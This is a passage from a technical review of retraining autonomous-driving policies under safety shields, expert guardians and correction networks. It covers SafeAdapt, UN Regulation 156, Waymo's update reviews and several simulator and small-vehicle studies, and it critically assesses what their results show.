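3. PPO trains the policy on a new task. If an update pushes a weight out of the box, the software moves it back to the edge. A weight of 0.80 that may change by 0.05 stops at 0.85, even if PPO wanted 0.88.

The proof has to cover every policy in the box at once, which takes a test that an optimiser can handle. Anisimov and colleagues add up the probabilities that the policy gives to safe actions and require

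total probability of safe actions > M/(1 + M)

where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. Take the car 29.2 metres from the van, where coasting and braking are safe and accelerating is not. M is 2, so the safe actions need more than two thirds of the probability. At least one of them then has more than a third, and accelerating has less than a third, so the most probable action is safe. The test also rejects some safe policies. With 45% for coasting, 15% for braking and 40% for accelerating, the policy would coast, but the safe total is only 60%.

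The method checks the whole box using *interval bound propagation*, which replaces each weight with a range and calculates the range of outputs that could result. The true outputs always lie within this range, but each layer of the network makes it wider than necessary. Deeper networks therefore tend to get smaller boxes, which limits how much they can learn.

The guarantee requires a finite number of states and actions, a safe action for every listed state, an original policy that already passes the test, and a finished policy that always takes its most probable action.

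Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two small grid worlds with ten random seeds. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid without falling through holes in the ice, and the holes move in the new task. They compared SafeAdapt with methods including elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that were important for the old task but sets no hard limit on these changes.

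| Training on the new task | Safe choices in the listed states, old task | Safe runs, old task | Goal reached, old task | Goal reached, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary PPO | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| PPO with EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The ordinary update left most individual choices safe, but nearly every run on the old lake included an unsafe one. In the second grid world, where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, test runs alone would have been misleading. Ordinary PPO and EWC made unsafe choices in 7% of the listed states, yet no run in the old task ended with a poisoned apple. SafeAdapt made no unsafe choices, but its certificate covers only safety in the old task, not performance, and its average reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with ordinary PPO.

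The certificate doesn't cover the new task. If a car moved to another city, the certificate would show that the car had kept its safe choices for the old streets, but the new streets would be untested. The safety labels also cover only the next step. A car 20 metres from the van at 20 m/s cannot hit it in the next tenth of a second, so all the car's actions would count as safe even though it can no longer stop. Engineers would have to label every unrecoverable state as unsafe, and Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield in future work. They also acknowledge that the method cannot yet handle continuous states, so it cannot be used on a real car for now.

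### UN rules on software updates

*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets rules for software updates in countries that apply it. Manufacturers need a certified system for managing updates, and each certificate lasts at most three years.

For every update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects a type-approved system, meaning one that an authority has approved for a whole model of vehicle. UNECE also requires the manufacturer to assess whether the update adds, alters or enables a function that was absent or switched off at approval. The manufacturer must consider whether the approval documents need changing, whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether the change affects the type approval. If the update leads to an extended or new approval, the software's identification number must change.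 The manufacturer must also record confirmation that the update has passed verification and validation.

The hardest question about a retrained driving policy is probably whether old test results still apply, because the network has changed even if the function's name and purpose have not. The requirements for managing updates do not specify a failure rate, a number of test drives or a test with the shield off, so the manufacturer has to justify its own choice of evidence.

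The rules have changed since 2021. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a working-group paper on how to interpret a later series of amendments. Under that interpretation, when a manufacturer updates cars already on the road, every type approval it assesses needs an identification number, unless the manufacturer plans no software updates for the system concerned.

### What Waymo has published

It is hard to find a first-hand account from an operator that updates a policy by reinforcement learning on public roads with a shield in place. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) comes closest, but Waymo does its reinforcement learning in simulation. On the road, a separate validation layer checks the trajectories that the learned model generates, much as a shield would.

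Experience from the road changes the policy more slowly. A program called the Critic searches records of driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those moments, trains the driving model on them and tests the result in simulation. It releases the new version only after a safety review. The account does not cover whether rejected trajectories become training data, or how well the model drives without the validation layer.

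Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that safety-relevant updates go through the same analysis as the original decision to deploy the cars. According to Favarò and colleagues, specialists report on each of the twelve criteria, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The review covers a complete configuration of hardware and software, so the driving model and its safeguards are evaluated together. Oh and colleagues' proof supports this approach when the shield is permanent.

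The board can also limit where a version drives, how quickly it spreads through the fleet and how far it may drive. A distance cap is useful when there is little evidence about the version's safety. If tests rule out only rates above one serious collision per 100,000 kilometres, a cap of 10,000 kilometres keeps the expected number of serious collisions at or below 0.1, provided driving conditions resemble those in the tests. Waymo can compare the early results with its predictions before it raises the cap.

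In a post of 24 September, Waymo (2026) still refers readers to these criteria. This is all the company's own description, and Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is.

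## Results from driving simulators and test vehicles

Most measurements of retraining behind a shield come from simulators and small test vehicles. In these tests, policies usually drive better and need fewer overrides after retraining. It is much harder to tell how much of that improvement would carry over to public roads.

### What the simulators contain

MetaDrive generates unlimited road layouts with traffic, cones and warning triangles, so researchers can train a policy on some layouts and test it on others. CARLA builds a detailed 3D world in a game engine and can simulate cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Researchers can also give the policy exact positions instead of sensor data. nuPlan uses recordings of real city driving. The policy under test drives one car, while the others can repeat their recorded movements.

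SUMO simulates large numbers of vehicles on a road network without producing camera images, and highway-env is a simple model of motorway traffic. The experiments described above used these two simulators mainly to test how well a shield protects a policy. The results below concern what a policy learns while a shield protects it.

### Two shields in CARLA

Zoon (2021) ran an early test of training with a shield in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*. Zoon trained a policy from scratch to drive a simulated Tesla along a single lane, first on an empty road and then behind other vehicles. The policy ranked its possible actions, and the shield executed the highest-ranked safe one.

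Zoon compared two shields. The first predicts the state an action leads to and checks whether that state is safe. The second compares the action with the one a simple, safe driving policy would choose, and allows a larger difference when the car is in less danger.

Training took 200 drives on the empty road and 1,000 in traffic. Each drive lasted at most 30 seconds, with one decision every 1.5 seconds, so the policy made no more than 20,000 decisions in traffic. Zoon trained five policies for each setting and tested each finished policy in 100 drives. The car never crashed during training with either shield, but without one it would have crashed within a few hundred metres at best.

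On the empty road, all the finished policies drove at about 22 to 23 m/s without a crash, and without a shield. These are the results in traffic:

| Training | Shield in the test | Collisions per km | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Off | 0.2 | 5.5 m/s |
| First shield, rejected actions recorded as collisions | Off | 0 | 6.0 m/s |
| Second shield, rejected actions recorded as collisions | Off | 0 | 6.0 m/s |
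| First shield, rejected actions penalised in the training loss | Off | 0 | 7.0 m/s |
| First shield, rejected actions not recorded | Off | 1.1 | 5.2 m/s |
| First shield, rejected actions not recorded | On | 0 | 6.5 m/s |

The policies in the last two rows clearly depended on the shield. They learned to speed up but not to avoid danger, and by the end of training the shield was rejecting about one action in three. With the shield off, collision rates also varied widely among the five policies, with a standard deviation of 1.8 collisions per kilometre.

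Once the policy received a record of each rejected action, it drove more safely with the shield removed than the policy trained without a shield. In the Snake experiments of Könighofer and colleagues, by contrast, penalties for blocked moves often failed to make up for the crashes the shielded agent never experienced. Zoon suggests that the shielded policies had more bad examples to learn from. The shield rejected actions more often than the unshielded car crashed, and some of those actions would not have led directly to a collision.

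The zeros in the table are based on at most 90 kilometres of driving (500 drives of up to 30 seconds at 6 m/s), which is too little to rule out a collision every 30 kilometres. Zoon saved each traffic policy at three points late in training and kept the best one. In the fourth row, he replaced one of the five training runs because a numerical error had stopped it from learning anything, so the 7.0 m/s figure does not reflect such failures.

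In one test with a stationary vehicle 140 metres ahead, the policy trained without a shield alternated between accelerating and braking at every decision once it came within 50 metres, and the car was still about 40 metres away when the drive ended. Most of the policies kept a large gap to the vehicle in front, possibly in part because of the long interval between decisions. One of Zoon's formulas gives the shortest distance at which a car can accelerate until the next decision and still stop in time. For a car at 6 m/s that accelerates at 2 m/s², brakes at 8 m/s² and keeps a 2-metre margin, this distance is 5 metres with a decision every 0.1 seconds and 18 metres with one every 1.5 seconds.

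Zoon planned a third test on a multi-lane road but ran out of time. CARLA ran in real time on his one computer, and simulations for a single setting took almost a week.

### An expert guardian in MetaDrive

In the same year, Peng and colleagues tested Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), in which a trained expert policy acts as the guardian. The learned policy controlled the steering, accelerator and brake directly and had to reach a destination while avoiding traffic and obstacles. It trained on 100 layouts for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, then tested the policy on 50 other layouts with the guardian off.

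The table gives a safety cost, which rises by 1 for each crash into a vehicle, cone or warning triangle:

| Policy | Destination reached | Safety cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| The expert itself | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| Offline reinforcement learning from the expert's drives | 72% | 0.24 |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) with a penalty for crashes | 68% | 8.68 |
| SAC with a limit on crashes | 65% | 2.21 |
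| Copying the expert's drives | 57% | 0.13 |

EGPO reached its destination nearly as often as the expert, with less than half the expert's safety cost. The policy that only copied the expert had the lowest safety cost, but it often failed to arrive and averaged 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO. EGPO also had almost no crashes during training.

The comparison with SAC favors EGPO because SAC had no expert to learn from. The expert was trained for a long time, in batches of 160,000 steps, each almost as large as EGPO's whole training run. When Peng and colleagues removed the driving reward, the policy learned only from takeovers and still reached its destination in 79% of drives. Much of the policy's skill therefore came from the guardian.

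Peng and colleagues repeated the training with weaker guardians, experts that reached the destination in only 60% and 30% of drives. This led to more crashes during training, and the final policies earned less reward. They suspect that an immature expert takes over at confusing moments. Xue and colleagues later designed TS2C, the value-based takeover rule described earlier, for imperfect guardians like these.

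The success rate also depended on how the guardian judged danger. It fell from 85% to 57% when the guardian followed a simple rule and took over whenever the car came too close to a vehicle or the road's edge. Peng and colleagues explain that it is hard to write rules for every dangerous situation.

Another experiment used a human guardian on a single road layout. The policy reached a 90% success rate after 15,000 steps, roughly 50 minutes of driving, while SAC with a limit on crashes needed 185,000 steps for a similar result. HACO, the human-guided method described earlier, followed this approach in 2022.

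### Improving a policy that can already drive

Most of the more recent studies start from a policy that can already drive. For SOAR-Flow, Li and colleagues had a conventional controller drive ten MetaDrive layouts and trained a policy to imitate it. The policy then continued training for one million steps on 20 new layouts, with a safety filter in place. They ran this with five random seeds.

Their measure of success is stricter than EGPO's. The car must arrive without a collision, leaving the road or any other safety violation. The filter was off in these tests, but a tracking controller still converted the policy's target points into steering and speed. The correction rates come from separate tests with the filter on.

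| Policy | Safe arrivals, filter off | Actions corrected, filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 70% | 3.33% |
| Cal-QL | 88% | 5.25% |
| PROTO-SAC | 91.6% | 3.86% |
| Gaussian-DSAC | 96% | 2.68% |
| SOAR-Flow | 100% | 0.72% |

The three methods in the middle are existing ways to continue training a policy. Two of them made the policy much better at driving without the filter, even though the filter overrode it more often than before. An engineer who looked only at the override rate would therefore have rejected both improvements.

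SOAR-Flow has the best result in both columns, but the conventional controller also arrived safely in every test, with an average return of 350.0 compared with 352.3 for SOAR-Flow. In this simulator, a million steps of retraining brought the network to about the level of a controller the researchers already had.

Some violations also occurred during training. The recorded safety cost was 0.18 for SOAR-Flow, 0.85 for Gaussian-DSAC and 18.22 for the baseline whose driving worsened during retraining.

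### SOAR-Flow on a ground vehicle

Li and colleagues then used a small uncrewed vehicle with lidar, cameras and radar. The policy first learned from 24 drives recorded by a human driver, who passed an obstacle 12 times on each side. It then continued training on two tasks with the filter active. In the first, one side of the obstacle was blocked. In the second, the vehicle drove a figure of eight around two obstacles.

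A third task tested whether the policy could handle something new. The vehicle had to take a 90-degree bend with two obstacles, a layout that had played no part in training. These are the shares of safe arrivals, from 20 drives per task:

| Task | Before retraining | Gaussian-DSAC | SOAR-Flow | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side blocked | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Figure of eight | 65% | 90% | 100% | 95% |
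| New bend | 55% | 90% | 95% | 85% |

The learned policies again drove without the filter but with the tracking controller. On the first task, retraining with SOAR-Flow also cut the correction rate from 4.31% to 0.68%. Li and colleagues used three training seeds but do not report how long the vehicle trained.

In the figure of eight, the SOAR-Flow policy finished in 15.4 seconds, compared with 16.7 for the conventional controller, and kept slightly further from the obstacles. The vehicle has to leave the first turn in a good position for the second, and a controller that plans only a short distance ahead can fail to position it correctly. This result is better evidence for retraining than the simulation, where the policy and the controller performed about equally.

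On the new bend, SOAR-Flow succeeded in 19 of 20 drives and the conventional controller in 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement from 11 successes before retraining to 19 afterward is too large to be easily explained that way. By the calculation in the previous section, even a perfect score in 20 drives is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

The conventional controller hit the second obstacle in at least one of its failures on the bend. The safety filter relies on the same kind of controller and the same safety conditions, so it could fail in the same way.

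### A new route and a hidden pedestrian

Hu and colleagues tested SAGE, their method based on predicted risk, on a sudden change of surroundings. A simulated car drove one long route with junctions, a roundabout, traffic lights and a motorway merge for 1,000 episodes. It then drove a different route for 500 episodes, where it met buses, fire engines and ambulances for the first time. The policy controlled only the acceleration, and the simulator handled lane changes.

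The baselines were SAC and FNI-RL, an earlier method that also learns to predict danger. After the switch, both reached their destination less often and had more collisions and red-light violations. SAGE's performance dropped much less and recovered faster. Its expert took over more often just after the switch and less often as training went on, as one would hope. Hu and colleagues present these results as curves and do not give exact figures.

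However, Hu and colleagues had trained a separate expert policy on each route and used it as SAGE's guardian there, so SAGE had help on the new route that SAC and FNI-RL lacked. The curves also show performance during training, when the expert could still take over, so part of SAGE's advantage after the switch may come from the expert's own driving. The experiment shows that a policy can learn a new route from a guardian already trained on it, but a car entering an unfamiliar city may not have such a guardian.

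A second experiment, in CARLA, repeated one rare event, in which a pedestrian stepped into the car's path from in front of a lorry stopped at the side of the road. Every half second, the policy chose one of nine combinations of braking, accelerating and steering. The expert had learned from human demonstrations and corrections.

The baseline, a form of deep Q-learning without an expert, still collided with the pedestrian after extended training. SAGE's policy first learned a cautious response and later drove faster and more smoothly, with more time left before a possible collision. The test repeated the same type of event, so a policy could do well just by learning to drive cautiously near parked lorries. It does not establish that the policy would also drive cautiously near a hedge that a child could run out from behind.

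### Recorded traffic made more dangerous

For a broader test, Hu and colleagues took 500 short scenes from recordings published by Waymo. In the normal version, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. In the adversarial version, software changed their paths to make dangerous encounters more likely, for example by having a car cut in sharply. The policies trained on 400 scenes, and the other 100 were for testing. The results are averages over five random seeds:

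| Method | Collisions, normal test scenes | Collisions, adversarial test scenes | Success, adversarial test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| TD3, another off-policy algorithm | 20.6% | 46.6% | 44.0% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 79.6% |

SAGE averaged 7.9 m/s in the adversarial test, compared with 8.4 m/s for SAC, so its improvement did not come from driving very slowly. The improvement also held up reasonably well on new scenes. SAGE's collision rate in adversarial traffic was 9.1% on the training scenes and 13.2% on the test scenes.

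The comparison with FNI-RL is more informative than the one with SAC, because FNI-RL also uses predictions of danger. SAGE had fewer than half as many collisions as FNI-RL in adversarial traffic. But FNI-RL had no expert, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the timing of SAGE's calls to the expert and how much from having an expert at all. A baseline that called the same expert at random moments, or whenever another car came close, would have separated the two effects.

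The expert here was a policy trained with standard reinforcement learning, and Hu and colleagues do not report its score. If it drove about as well as SAC, SAGE's policy ended up far better than the expert that served as its guardian. If the expert was much better than SAC, SAGE's policy may only have caught up with it.

The researchers show four dangerous scenes that the trained policy could handle without the expert. They do not state explicitly that the expert was also off for the scores in the table. It is also unclear whether every method faced the same traffic. During training, the software generated dangerous movements in response to the current policy. If it also did this in the final tests, each method faced different traffic.

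### Eighty indoor drives

Hu and colleagues also tested SAGE on a small vehicle that drove indoors at 0.35 to 0.46 m/s. They had first built a simulation with the same map and obstacles. The vehicle had to pass through a narrow gap, go round a large barrier, cross the path of a moving obstacle, and deal with one that approached head-on and then cut in. They ran each method 20 times on each task.

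SAGE's policy reached the goal in all 80 drives. HG-DAgger, which imitates an expert who takes over when necessary, came second with 70, and SAC succeeded in 47. A conventional planner succeeded in all 40 drives with fixed obstacles but in only 18 of 40 with moving ones. Hu and colleagues do not specify whether the expert could take over in these 80 drives. If so, the perfect score would reflect the combined performance of the policy and the expert.

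In the crossing task, the researchers tracked the policy over nine rounds of driving and further training. The expert usually stopped abruptly when the obstacle cut across the vehicle's path, but the policy gradually learned to steer behind the obstacle and keep moving. A policy that copied every correction would have learned to stop, so this small example suggests that a policy can learn from a cautious expert without becoming equally cautious.

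### Repair on 1,708 recorded scenarios

Guan and Li tested their correction network, which leaves the original policy unchanged, in 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, many of them unusual or dangerous. Under the original policy, the vehicle collided or left the drivable area in 244 of these scenarios.

For comparison, they also retrained all of the original policy's weights with ordinary reinforcement learning. Some figures in this table follow from the percentages that they report:

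| | Original policy | Ordinary retraining | Correction network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios made safe | – | 111 of 244 | 117 of 244 |
| Safe scenarios made unsafe | – | 593 of 1,464 | 13 of 1,464 |
| Unsafe scenarios in total | 244 | 726 | 140 |

Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, based on the 117 of 244 unsafe scenarios that the correction network repaired. The network also caused 13 new failures, so the total fell to 140, a reduction of about 43%.

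Ordinary retraining repaired almost as many scenarios but tripled the total number of failures. Both methods trained only on scenarios in which the original policy had driven unsafely, which makes forgetting likely, so the result is weaker evidence for leaving the original policy alone than it appears. Guan and Li did not test a baseline that mixed in ordinary driving or limited how far the policy could change.

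The correction network intervened in about 202 of the 244 unsafe scenarios. In the other 42, the original failure presumably happened again. In another 85, the network intervened but the car still crashed or left the road. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, but the researchers do not report how many.

In scenarios that were already safe, the network intervened 1.2% of the time, and the average scores for comfort, efficiency and compliance changed by less than half a point. For the unsafe scenarios, Guan and Li report only whether the car stayed safe, not how the network kept it safe. In the red-light case described earlier, the network avoided a collision by making the car speed up as it approached the junction. A full assessment would also need to check whether such repairs break traffic rules.

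The correction network was on during the test and has to stay on, because the original policy is as unsafe as before. This study therefore measured how well permanent correction works, while the other studies tried to reduce a policy's reliance on correction.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Setting | Protection during training | Amount of training | Final test | Protection in the test | Main result |
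|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoon | CARLA, one lane with traffic | Shield | 1,000 drives, 5 runs | 100 drives per policy | Off | 0 collisions per km, against 0.2 after unshielded training |
| Peng and colleagues | MetaDrive | Expert policy | 200,000 steps, 5 runs | 50 new layouts | Off | 85% arrivals, against 65% for SAC with a crash limit |
| Li and colleagues | MetaDrive | Filter | 1 million steps, 5 runs | The 20 training layouts | Off, tracking controller on | Safe arrivals up from 70% to 100% |
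| Li and colleagues | Ground vehicle | Filter | Not reported, 3 runs | 20 drives per task | Off, tracking controller on | Safe arrivals on a new bend up from 55% to 95% |
| Hu and colleagues | Waymo recordings | Expert policy | 400 scenes, 5 runs | 100 new scenes | Not stated for the scores | 13.2% collisions in adversarial traffic, against 43.8% for SAC |
| Hu and colleagues | Indoor vehicle | Expert | Not reported in full | 80 drives | Not stated | 80 arrivals, against 47 for SAC |
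| Guan and Li | nuPlan | Simulation only | Not reported | 1,708 scenarios | On | Unsafe scenarios down from 244 to 140 |

The last column can't be read as a ranking because its figures don't all measure the same thing. EGPO and SOAR-Flow both drove in MetaDrive, for example, but the gap between 100% and 85% doesn't show which did better, because their tests defined success differently. A car in the EGPO test could hit a cone and still count as successful if it reached its destination, while the same crash would have counted as a failure for SOAR-Flow.

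The tasks also differed. EGPO was tested on unfamiliar layouts, whereas SOAR-Flow was retrained and tested on the same ones. EGPO learned from scratch in 200,000 steps and controlled the steering itself. SOAR-Flow began with a policy that could already drive, trained for five times as long and left the steering to a tracking controller. EGPO's test also seems to have been harder, since its guardian, an expert, reached the destination in 86% of drives, while SOAR-Flow's guardian, a conventional controller, reached it in all of them.

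Collision rates are also hard to compare. Zoon counted collisions per kilometre on a straight road, while Hu and colleagues measured the share of scenes with a collision, in traffic designed to cause one. A rate of 13.2% in such traffic is not an estimate of how often the car would crash on ordinary trips.

Override rates depend on how often the shield checks the car's decisions. One correction in a 30-second drive is 5% of decisions if the car decides every 1.5 seconds, but 0.33% if it decides ten times a second.

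Comparisons within a study, between the same policy before and after retraining, are more reliable. The studies of SOAR-Flow and the correction network both include one. The weakest comparisons are between a method that uses an expert and a baseline that doesn't, because they don't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the expert's help.

### Traffic that follows a recording

In a replayed scene, the car under test may brake for a pedestrian who was not in its path in the original recording. The car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the test car, although a real driver would probably have braked. The simulator then logs a collision that is not the policy's fault.

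The opposite error is more worrying. A policy may pull out in front of a recorded car and avoid a crash only because that car happened to slow down during the recording. On the road, the driver might speed up instead.

Simulated drivers that react to other cars follow programmed rules, which a policy can learn to exploit. For example, if every simulated driver brakes when a car cuts in, cutting in appears safe. The shield offers limited protection because it may rely on equally optimistic assumptions about other drivers.

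Simulator tests overestimate safety less when they include adversarial traffic, but the software can generate only the kinds of danger its designers made possible. A policy that copes with sharp cut-ins may still be unable to handle a cyclist who falls over or a police officer who waves cars through a red light.

### Perfect information

The simulator gave Zoon's policy and shields the exact position and speed of every vehicle. He leaves tests with inaccurate information to future work. Their absence is probably the most important gap in his results, because perception errors can use up a shield's safety margin.

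The later studies are somewhat more realistic. SOAR-Flow's policy in MetaDrive received 240 simulated distance measurements, and SAGE's policy received 72 in the Waymo scenes. In the CARLA test, the lorry actually hid the pedestrian. But simulated measurements like these usually leave out problems such as rain on the sensor, reflections from a wet road or a white van that the software mistakes for the sky.

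The clean data affect the training as well as the test score. If the simulated shield never makes a mistake, the policy's training records contain no false alarms or missed obstacles. The two vehicle studies used real sensors, which makes their results valuable despite the small number of drives, but the vehicles drove in prepared areas among a few known obstacles.

### Small, slow vehicles

SAGE's indoor vehicle moves at 0.46 m/s and receives ten commands a second, so it travels less than 5 centimetres between commands. A car at 20 m/s would travel 2 metres. If the brakes react 0.2 seconds late, the small vehicle moves another 9 centimetres and the car another 4 metres. This delay could cause a serious crash on a road, even though nobody would notice it indoors.

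The difference in braking distance is even larger, because braking distance increases with the square of the speed. With the same braking force relative to its weight, the car needs almost 1,900 times the distance the indoor vehicle needs to stop. The indoor vehicle can wait to brake until it is almost touching an obstacle, whereas the car in the parked-van example has to begin a gentle stop 67 metres away. Tests on the indoor vehicle therefore provide little evidence about whether retraining teaches a policy to plan that far ahead.

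Small vehicles can also be tested with the shield off, because a crash usually does little damage. These tests cannot simply be repeated with a full-sized car around other people, so the evidence for such a car would have to come from a simulator or a closed track.

The small number of drives is another limit. If SAGE's 80 successes were independent, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%, or about one drive in 27. The drives covered only four tasks in the same building, over too short a period to show what happens when a policy keeps retraining for months while the vehicle's brakes wear, its sensors get dirty and the roads change.
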